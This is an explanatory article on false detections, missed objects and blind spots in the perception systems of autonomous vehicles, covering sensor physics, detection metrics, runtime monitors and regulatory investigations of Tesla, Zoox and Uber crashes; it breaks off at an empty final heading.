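# Detecting hallucinations and blind spots in AI perception systems

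## What are hallucinations and blind spots in machine perception?

Machine perception is the part of an autonomous machine that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a driverless car, a drone or a mobile robot, this description is usually a list of objects, with the class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), position and often speed of each. When the list includes an object that is not there, engineers call the error a false detection, a false positive or a hallucination. A missed object is one that is present and relevant to the machine but absent from the list. A system has a blind spot when misses recur in one region around the vehicle, under one condition or for one kind of object.

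Most road vehicles under test combine several sensors because each provides different information. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, compares three of them. Cameras capture edges, colour and light, which help to tell a bus from a truck, but they measure depth poorly. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce accurate 3D points, typically out to 50–150 m. Radar reaches 200–300 m and measures speed directly, but its points are fewer and less precise.

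### One scene, from sensor to planner

In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) had a driverless racing car approach a stopped car on a real track at nearly 60 metres per second. The driverless car, which their team raced in Abu Dhabi in 2025, carries seven cameras, three LiDARs and four radars.

Each type of sensor has its own detector. One neural network draws boxes in the camera images, and another places 3D boxes in the merged LiDAR cloud. For radar, a program without a neural network drops weak echoes and points outside the track, then groups the rest into clusters. The fusion stage matches detections that agree in time and place. Camera boxes have no depth, so the software projects the LiDAR points into the image and gives each box the most common distance among the points inside it. A tracker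 then links the fused detections over time into objects with a position and a speed, which the planner uses to choose a path.

The racing car first detected the stopped car at about 80 m. The tracker opened a provisional entry and gave it the racing car's speed, since opponents normally drive about as fast. It held the entry back until enough further detections matched it (typically three to five, according to the team), which took 150 milliseconds. By then the gap was 68.81 m and the speed estimate had fallen to 6.64 m/s. At 57.35 m, one second before a collision, the estimate was close to zero.

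Waiting for repeated detections before accepting an object filters out hallucinations, because a sporadic false detection rarely recurs in the right place. But the system also accepts every real object later, and a vehicle moving at 60 m/s travels 9 m during the wait.

Errors can enter at any point along this chain. In another of the team's tests, the car in front hid a stopped car, which came into view only at 51.74 m, when the racing car pulled out to overtake. Radar reflections produce ghost points. If the sensors' clocks or mounting positions are misaligned, fusion pairs the wrong reports. The tracker treats two objects as duplicates if their recent positions are very close together and deletes the newer one, so it could in principle delete a real car.

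The planner has few ways to detect any of this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a pipeline in which every module relies on the correctness of the one before it. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modular systems often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, so the planner acts on each detected object without access to the image it came from. An upstream error affects the planner only if it changes information the planner uses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, includes an obstacle's existence, position and class in this information.

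A hallucinated object appears in the list of detected objects, so a later stage can check it against the next frame or another sensor, but a missed object leaves no entry to check. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call this failure silent because the planner gets no indication that anything is missing, and the rest of the output may look normal.

### Counting correct, false and missed detections

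To count errors, researchers compare the system's output with the ground truth, a correct list of objects that human annotators have usually drawn up or checked. They try to match each reported box to a real object. A matched box is a correct detection, an unmatched box is a false detection, and an unmatched object is a missed object. Each object can be matched only once, so a duplicate box on the same pedestrian counts as a false detection.

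What counts as a match is a convention, and *SimBEV* (2025) sets the two common ones side by side. One uses overlap: intersection over union (IoU) divides the area or volume that two boxes share by the total that they cover together,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

To count a detection as correct, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, require the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5 in camera images. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) requires 0.7, following the protocol of KITTI, an older dataset from Karlsruhe. Caesar and colleagues instead use the distance between the two centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, because overlap thresholds penalise small objects heavily. If a detector places every object 0.7 m too far away, a car 4.5 m long and aligned with the line of sight still has an IoU of 0.73 and passes the KITTI threshold. A pedestrian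 whose box is 0.6 m deep has an IoU of zero, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the detection counts as false. Under a centre-distance limit of 1 m, both objects count as found.

If the rule also requires the classes to match, a pedestrian reported as a cyclist counts as one false detection and one miss, even though the planner still receives an obstacle in the right place.

Ground-truth labels are also incomplete. Annotators of nuScenes labelled an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point fell on it, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the official scoring excludes objects without any such point. An undetected pedestrian whom neither sensor registered therefore does not count as a miss. Keser and Knoll also show KITTI images in which the detector found distant vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had left out, and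 strict scoring would count these correct detections as hallucinations.

### The threshold trade-off

A detector assigns each candidate object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards any candidate below a chosen threshold. In a hypothetical street scene with ten real objects, a detector returns thirteen candidates.

| Score | What is really there |
|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 | three cars |
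| 0.84 | a van |
| 0.77 | a pedestrian |
| 0.71 | a pole, reported as a pedestrian |
| 0.62 | a cyclist |
| 0.55 | a pedestrian |
| 0.46 | a bush, reported as a pedestrian |
| 0.38 | a pedestrian, half hidden |
| 0.31 | a street sign, reported as a cyclist |
| 0.22 | a distant cyclist |
| 0.14 | a reflection, reported as a car |

The tenth real object, a child behind the van, has no candidate at all. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

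precision = correct / (correct + false), recall = correct / (correct + missed).

| Threshold | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.75 removes all four hallucinations but adds four misses. No threshold gets everything right, because the pole scores higher than the cyclist and the detector misses the child at every threshold. Average precision (AP), the usual benchmark score, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. AP is useful for ranking detectors, but a vehicle runs at one threshold, and AP doesn't measure how many pedestrians the detector misses at that threshold.

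In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors, trained on car data, on recordings from a bicycle in Munich. They counted errors using a score threshold of 0.3 and a matching distance of 2 m. The detectors that found more pedestrians also mistook more poles, vegetation and street furniture for people. Further training on bicycle data removed most of these false detections, but the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false detections remained across detector designs. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a miss worse than a false detection for pedestrians and cyclists, which is a reason to set a low threshold. Deciding how low is harder, because a car that often brakes for false detections is also dangerous.

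### Three kinds of blind spot

Some space has no sensor coverage, either because the sensors' mounting or field of view leaves a gap or because another object blocks the view, like the car that hid the stopped one on the racetrack. Other areas are hidden from only one type of sensor. On the same racing car, the rear wing blocks the LiDARs' view to the back, so only the rear camera and rear radar detect a car behind it, and the tracker gets fewer updates about that car.

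A detector can also fail to recognise objects that the sensors register. The Munich experiment isolates this case rather well. With its original training, a common LiDAR detector called CenterPoint reached an AP of 68.5% on vehicles and 27.9% on pedestrians. After further training on automatically generated labels from the bicycle, it reached 59.7% on pedestrians with the same sensors and test scenes. Some of the gain came from fewer false detections, but the detector also found pedestrians it had previously missed, so the data must already have contained usable laser returns from them. The test set has only 86 frames from three scenes, and the exact figures might well differ on other streets.

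A degraded sensor creates a different kind of blind spot when the system doesn't detect the degradation. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of an insect on a rear camera lens, which appeared as a giant fly in the all-round view that the software stitched together. Their other example, calibration drift, is less conspicuous. A knock or a change of temperature shifts the camera slightly, and the software then computes positions in a coordinate frame that no longer fits the car, so it still lists objects but puts them in the wrong places.

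The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More training data will not help with a region that no sensor covers, and an extra camera may not help if the detector has never learned to recognise a cyclist from the new camera's angle.

### A wider sense of "hallucination"

Nascimento and colleagues use a definition borrowed from psychology: a perception hallucination is a failure in which the system produces a percept without a matching stimulus in the environment, and the control software treats it as real. They consider only the information that passes from perception to control, regardless of the underlying fault, and distinguish six types of hallucination. To study them, they altered this information in a simulated car that had to cross a stream of traffic.

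| Type | What reaches the control software | Setting in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | vehicles at the wrong distance | all distances multiplied by one random factor between 0 and 2 |
| Angular drift | vehicles in the wrong direction | a rotation of 5 to 25 degrees |
| Phantom perception | a vehicle that does not exist | one fictitious crossing car |
| Missed detection | no entry for a real vehicle | one crossing car removed |
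| Blind region | no entries for a whole sector | a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide on the left |
| Latency | outdated positions | a delay of about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds |

Five of the six significantly raised the odds of a collision in that scenario; linear drift was the exception.

The classification is useful because it covers errors of position and timing, which a count of false and missed objects omits. The definition matches the classification less well, because a missed car is a stimulus without a percept, the reverse of what the psychological term describes. A missed car fits the definition only if "percept" means the whole picture of the road.

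Other authors use the word more narrowly. When reviewing earlier simulations, even Nascimento and colleagues reserve "hallucinated objects" for reported objects with no real counterpart, meaning false detections. In research on vision-language models, which describe images in text, *HaloProbe* (2026) sorts the objects a model mentions into correct and hallucinated ones. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* (2025) calls a description hallucinated if it contains things absent from the detector's above-threshold list. By that definition, a model that correctly mentions the child behind the van would be hallucinating, because the detector missed the child. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no universal definition. These differences in definition alone often make "hallucination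 rates" from different papers impossible to compare.

### What a monitor does, and how to score one

A monitor is a separate function that checks during operation whether the perception output can be trusted. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes it as a component that runs alongside the network without changing it, observes the network's inputs, internal layers or outputs, and raises an alert. According to Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a car that drives itself without supervision can then carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, and one that relies on a human as backup can hand over control. They call this kind of run-time error detection "introspection", though the word also has a narrower sense that covers monitors that read the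 detector's internal signals.

The monitor has no ground truth while the car is driving. Annotators produce it afterwards, and on the racetrack it came from position logs that the teams exchanged after a session. If the car had the correct list of objects while driving, the planner could use it directly and the car would not need the detector. Developers can train and test a monitor on labelled recordings, but on the road the monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs.

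Testing a monitor requires a rule for deciding which frames are faulty. Keser and Knoll, like Yatbaz and colleagues in *TRIM*, count a frame as faulty if at least one real object has no matching detection. The street scene above is faulty at all four thresholds under this rule. The rule doesn't count hallucinations, so a frame in which the detector found every real object but also reported four phantoms would pass as correct.

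Given such labels, a monitor's recall is the share of faulty frames that it flags, though Keser and Knoll instead report the share that it misses. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct frames that it flags. A monitor that flags every frame has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100%, so neither figure means much alone. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the proportion of faulty frames, which was about 15% (918 of 6,019) in the test data of *TRIM*. If 150 of 1,000 frames are faulty, a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 120 faulty frames and 170 correct ones, so most of its alarms are false.

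Most monitors give each frame an alarm score, and the engineer chooses the cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the quality of the scores without fixing a cut-off. It equals the probability that a random faulty frame gets a higher alarm score than a random correct one. Suppose three faulty frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty frame scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. Catching all three faulty frames requires lowering the cut-off to 0.4, which also causes a false alarm on the correct frame that scored 0.7.

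## Why do these errors happen?

Some perception errors occur before any neural network runs. The software in radar, LiDAR and stereo cameras computes each position from an assumption about the path the signal took, and the position is wrong whenever that assumption fails. Other errors arise in the detector, which can miss or misclassify an object even when the data is good.

### Echoes, reflections and glare

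A radar calculates distance from the time a radio wave takes to return, on the assumption that the wave travelled straight out and straight back. Guardrails, tunnel walls and parked trucks reflect radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so an echo can also take an indirect path. Suppose a car is 40 m ahead and a wall runs parallel to the road, 4 m to the left. A wave that bounces off the wall on the way out and again on the way back covers 81.6 m and arrives from 11 degrees to the left. The software halves the distance and places a second car 40.8 m away in that direction, behind the wall, at the position of the first car's mirror image.

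Such a ghost moves smoothly as the real car moves, so a tracker that waits for repeated detections may well accept it as a real object. The racing team in Abu Dhabi could discard radar points outside the track, but on a city street, discarding points beyond a guardrail could remove real people on the pavement behind it.

Indirect echoes can also make a radar miss an object. Part of the object's echo comes back directly, and part bounces off the road. If the two parts arrive half a wavelength out of step, they partly cancel each other. The wavelength of a typical car radar is about 4 mm, so a small change in distance can make an echo fade or return.

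LiDAR relies on the same assumption for light. A clean pane of glass reflects only about 8% of a pulse that hits it squarely and lets most of the rest through. If the pulse hits at an angle, the reflected part travels away from the sensor. A glass wall may therefore produce no points, while the objects behind it appear as if the glass weren't there. A mirror deflects the pulse onto another object and back, and the software places that object behind the mirror, in the direction of the original pulse. Polished car bodies do this to a lesser degree. Infobae's *Desarrollan nueva detección 3D para que los coches autónomos vean mejor que el humano* (2026), a news report on optical research at the University of Arizona, gives the example of a 3D sensor that works on a matt wall but fails on a shiny metal bumper.

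Droplets in rain and fog scatter some of the laser light straight back, which can create points in empty air close to the sensor. They also weaken the rest of the light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. If visibility is 100 m, a pulse travels that full distance to a car 50 m away and back, so the sensor receives roughly 5% of the light it would in clear air. That may be too little to detect a dark car.

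A camera pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a limit. When a low sun shines into the lens, stray light can push every pixel in part of the image to that limit, so they all have the same maximum value. A pedestrian there produces the same pixel values as an empty road. A shorter exposure brings back detail in the bright area but leaves the shadows too dark to read.

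Hardware faults add to these effects. Nascimento and colleagues describe damaged image chips that corrupt part of a picture or lose the whole frame, contamination that leaves black pixels, and defects that cause dark columns in the image. Some faults last until someone replaces the part, while intermittent ones, such as a loose LiDAR connection that fails only at certain temperatures, are harder to reproduce in a workshop. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci catalogued the ways a vehicle camera can fail, wrote software to generate the corresponding images, and ran six object detectors on them.

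Detectors can perform poorly even when the camera is working, for example when it films flashing emergency lights, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. The researchers tested only video cameras and did not know whether the effect had contributed to crashes of Tesla cars, which also used other sensors.

### Stereo cameras and repeated patterns

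A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. Matching software takes a small patch of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the patch that shows the same point. The horizontal shift between the two is the disparity, *d*. It gives the distance *Z* through a formula that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, states as

Z = f × B / d,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B*, the baseline, is the distance between the cameras. A baseline of 0.3 m is common on self-driving vehicles, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object at 20 m has a disparity of 15 pixels.

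Now suppose the object is a fence whose slats repeat every 10 cm. At 20 m, the pattern repeats every 5 pixels in the image, so the correct patch has neighbours on both sides that look almost the same. If the software matches a slat to the one next to it, the disparity becomes 20 or 10 pixels, so the fence appears at 15 m or 30 m. An error of two slats puts it at 12 m or 60 m.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities, led by Sara Rampazzi, studied this failure. According to the University of Florida's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026), they found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle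 closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough. An attacker could exploit this, but Rampazzi stresses that striped fences and other regular structures can cause the error without any interference.

The two families of stereo software work differently, but both can struggle when candidate matches look alike. According to *ShotcreteDepth* (2026), the conventional standard in industry is semi-global matching, which compares patches and favours smooth surfaces. Neural networks now dominate research. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) explains that many of them replace the hand-written comparison with a learned one but still score a range of candidate disparities for each pixel. Learned features don't remove the ambiguity if the candidates look alike. Fast networks often search the full range only in a coarse version of the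 image and then refine the result nearby, so a wrong choice at the coarse stage may be hard to undo.

The wrong distance can also come with high confidence, according to *Как простой узор может обмануть систему беспилотного автомобиля*, a Russian report on rusdtp.ru based on an Earth.com article. The university's announcement does not mention confidence, but the claim is plausible because one slat matches its neighbour almost perfectly, so a confidence measure based on the quality of the best match will be high. Comparing the best match with the second best would reveal the problem, because the two are nearly equal.

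For conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's team proposes a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the selection of a wrong distance. For AI systems, the team modified the models themselves so that they respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers this to training on more examples of troublesome patterns, which would leave the cause in place. The team tested the repairs in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed test site, but the announcement includes no error rates from before or after the repairs, so it is hard to judge how well they work. A repair that only rejects ambiguous matches would leave a hole in the depth map where the fence should be, so the system might miss the fence instead of misjudging its distance. The team will present the study in November at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference.

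The university calls the vulnerability "previously overlooked", which is too strong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), another textbook, describes repetitive patterns as a standard problem for stereo vision, and *DepthVanish* (2025) had already used patterns with regular gaps to disrupt stereo networks and a commercial depth camera. Physical patches affected the networks less than digital ones did. The vehicle test matters more than the discovery of the weakness because it connects a matching error to a braking decision.

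Besides repetition, bad matches can come from blank walls, where every patch looks alike, and from points that only one of the two cameras can see. *Active Stereo Without Pattern Projector* (Bartolomei, 2023) adds another cause, materials whose appearance changes with the viewing angle, such as shiny metal. Each camera sees the highlights on such a surface in different places, and the software may match the highlights instead of the surface. Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024), in *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, found that trick-art images cause stereo depth errors, and that in a simulator these errors could lead a drone to hit an obstacle.

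The same matching error causes a larger depth error when the object is further away. In the example above, a disparity one pixel too small makes an object at 20 m appear to be at 21.4 m, and an object at 60 m appear to be at 75 m. Mounting the cameras further apart improves precision at long range, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that it also enlarges the blind spot directly in front of them.

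### How the detector itself goes wrong

The detector needs enough data on an object to recognise it, and the amount falls quickly with distance. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide receives about 87 points at 20 m. At 80 m, the gaps between beams are four times as wide in both directions, and the pedestrian receives about five points. If a parked car hides half of the pedestrian, two or three points are left, and a signpost could produce the same pattern.

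Rare kinds of object are also hard to detect because training reduces the network's total error over all examples, and common objects account for most of that total. With 100,000 cars and 50 wheelchair users in the training data, a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still find 99.95% of the objects. Kinds of object that the annotators did not label at all are even harder to detect. Training usually treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so the network learns to give low scores to these objects and to the distant vehicles that annotators leave out by mistake.

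Distribution shift, a difference between training and road conditions, also affects the detection of common objects. For example, the car-trained detectors missed pedestrians when used on a bicycle in Munich. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that the only remedy they know of for unfamiliar situations is training on large amounts of data that represent every possible road condition. They consider this very hard because collecting and labelling data is expensive and no dataset can cover everything. Artificial training data is cheaper, but it can worsen performance on real roads.

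A network can also recognise an appearance correctly and still report an object that is not there. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes a van with a picture of cyclists on its back, which image-recognition software mistook for real cyclists. The camera image does show cyclists, but a sensor that measures depth makes it much easier to tell that they are flat and part of the van.

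Detectors can also miss objects when they remove duplicate boxes. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and many remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose overlap with it (IoU) exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and each has a box 40 pixels wide and equally tall. If the boxes are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 30 of the 50 pixels of width they cover together, an IoU of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower score and misses that pedestrian, even if the score was 0.9. A limit of 0.7 would keep both boxes but also more real duplicates. DETR, a detector design from Facebook's AI researchers, doesn't need this step because its training pairs each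 real object with exactly one output, so the network learns to avoid duplicates.

Training also pushes scores towards the extremes. A common penalty for a labelled object is −ln(p), where *p* is the score that the network gives to the correct class. The penalty is 0.105 at a score of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99, so training keeps favouring higher scores long after the network has the right answer. The labels don't record doubt either. An annotator marks a blurred figure as a pedestrian or leaves it out, and no example is labelled "impossible to tell". The network can therefore give a pole on an unfamiliar street a high score as a pedestrian.

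### A stop sign in fog and low light

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how weather, light and occlusion affect detection. Using the CARLA driving simulator, they tested whether five camera detectors could detect a stop sign as a car approached it at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). Two were versions of YOLO, a fast single-pass design, and three were variants of DETR. All five had been trained on MS COCO, a general photo collection not specific to driving.

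For each image, the team averaged the five scores for the stop sign, after setting any score below 0.20 to zero. The average had to reach 0.75 while the car could still stop comfortably. They computed the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

with the speed *s* in km/h, the reaction time *r* in seconds and the friction coefficient *f* of the road. With a reaction time of one second, this gives 25.8 m on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 50.7 m on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25).

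The first set of simulations covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and occlusion. In many of them, including the one with clear weather and an unobstructed sign, the average score of YOLOv8, the example detector, passed 0.75 in time. Thicker fog consistently lowered the scores, whether or not something hid part of the sign. Objects in front of the sign delayed its recognition. Scores varied most in dense fog with the sun below the horizon. Overall, poor light from fog or a low sun had the greatest effect, and detection was less robust at greater distances. A smaller number of tests with a real vehicle showed degradation in the same direction.

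The test is strict because a single detector can cause a failure. If one misses the sign, the other four must average almost 0.94 to bring the mean to 0.75. A failed test therefore does not mean that every detector missed the sign, and the result can't be read as a miss rate. The test is lenient about rain, because the team applied the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m even in rainy simulations. A real car on a wet road would need to recognise the sign at about twice that distance.

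### Which errors leave a trace

These causes leave different evidence for a monitor to find. When non-maximum suppression removes a pedestrian's box from the output, the box and its score of 0.9 still exist inside the detector. A pedestrian with five LiDAR points may have produced a weak response in some layer of the network, even if the final score was too low. When stereo matching places a fence at the wrong depth, the two camera images still contain the repeated pattern that caused the error, but a detector that receives only the depth map gets a fence at 15 m and no sign of the ambiguity.

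Some errors happen because the sensor data lack the necessary information, as when pixels are saturated, a laser pulse never returns or a van hides a child. If scenes with and without a pedestrian produce identical sensor data, the network's layer outputs and scores will also be identical. A monitor that uses only those signals must then produce the same output for both scenes, however well its developers trained it. It can learn that washed-out images often go with misses and raise an alarm for both, but it cannot tell which scene has the pedestrian. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as a frame from before the glare or data from a sensor that the sun does not blind.

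## What harm have they done on the road?

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating what happens when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. The investigation, EA26002, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

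### Tesla's degradation monitor

The suspected defect is in degradation detection, a function that should notice when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added this function. Noticing poor visibility is easier than detecting the objects that glare or dust hides. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage in March, the function failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Through Tesla's answers, the agency also found more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

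The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report with the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla later concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it, and the other six would apparently have happened anyway.

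Tesla has said little in public about the case. It did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment in March, according to Transport Topics, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) it asked the regulator to withhold marked parts of its data on eight incidents. Tesla says new software has solved the problem of glare. The NHTSA document that closed the preliminary stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation. The name suggests that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in bright areas. But it could not recover detail from a pixel that has reached its limit, or light that fog has scattered away.

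In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, along with their alarm thresholds. These counts would give each version's recall and false-alarm rate. The crash files can't provide either, because they leave out every fog bank where the monitor warned in time, or where it gave no warning but an attentive driver braked.

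The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A correct alert doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it, and the reports suggest that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. Tesla's publicity may have contributed to this. In one post that the regulator cites, Tesla claims that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", while small print on its website requires active supervision.

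The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only perception. The letter does not reveal the document's contents, so it can't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, but those figures would cover all weather and not show how much of the driving was in fog or glare. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

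The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for one of them, on false braking, to 23 September (NHTSA, 2026). The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October and lists no recall or closure.

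### Smoke in front of a robotaxi

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had a related failure in a vehicle with no driver to warn, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had closed off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed. Zoox identified no injuries.

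Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles in July and installed an update. The old version already had some ability to detect heavy smoke, and the vehicles carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, but these did not prevent the failure. Zoox says its review found no other event of this kind, and it is well placed to search for them because it operates its whole fleet. But the software had been on the road for less than three months, so one event gives little indication of how often it would fail in smoke.

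### A pedestrian with changing labels

Detecting an object doesn't always help the planner. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 110 m away, more than twice the 47 m stopping distance that the formula above gives for dry asphalt.

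The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane and an "other" object to stay where it was. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it failed to predict that she would continue into the car's path.

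The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A scoring rule that ignored class would have counted Herzberg as detected. The crash shows why an object's class can matter even when its position is right, and why the tracker should keep an object's history when its label changes. Perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB said the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management.

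### Braking for nothing

Uber's delay was meant to limit the harm from false alarms. Another Tesla investigation, PE22002, looked into what drivers call phantom braking and whether such errors cause much harm. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency opened the investigation in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Excluding duplicates, the file lists 25,900 incidents, most of them reported to Tesla.

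Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. These accounts are consistent with false detections, but the document does not establish what the software had detected in each case, and a fault in the planner could also make a car brake on an empty road. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which is a reason to suspect the change but does not prove that it was the cause.

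The regulator identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes, drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. The risk depends on how closely that vehicle follows. If a car loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 8.9 × 1.5, or about 13 m. At 30 m/s, a driver who keeps a two-second distance has a gap of 60 m, but one who follows at 10 m hits the car in front.

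Reports also became rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure. In early 2022, Tesla had released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking, which may explain part of the decline. But complaints had also risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage, so fading publicity could account for some of it. NHTSA cites a low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case, but states that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

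Hard braking has led to crashes elsewhere. In December 2022 the agency opened an inquiry into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after other road users ran into the back of Cruise cars that braked suddenly. It closed the inquiry in August 2024, after Cruise recalled about 1,200 vehicles for a software update. These crashes show that sudden braking is dangerous, but they don't measure the harm from hallucinations, because a car can also brake hard for a real cyclist whose path it has misjudged.

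Reducing false braking may lead a system to miss more objects. In the visibility case, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of misses. Tesla needed six more weeks to answer this question in full.

### The same crossing with and without an error

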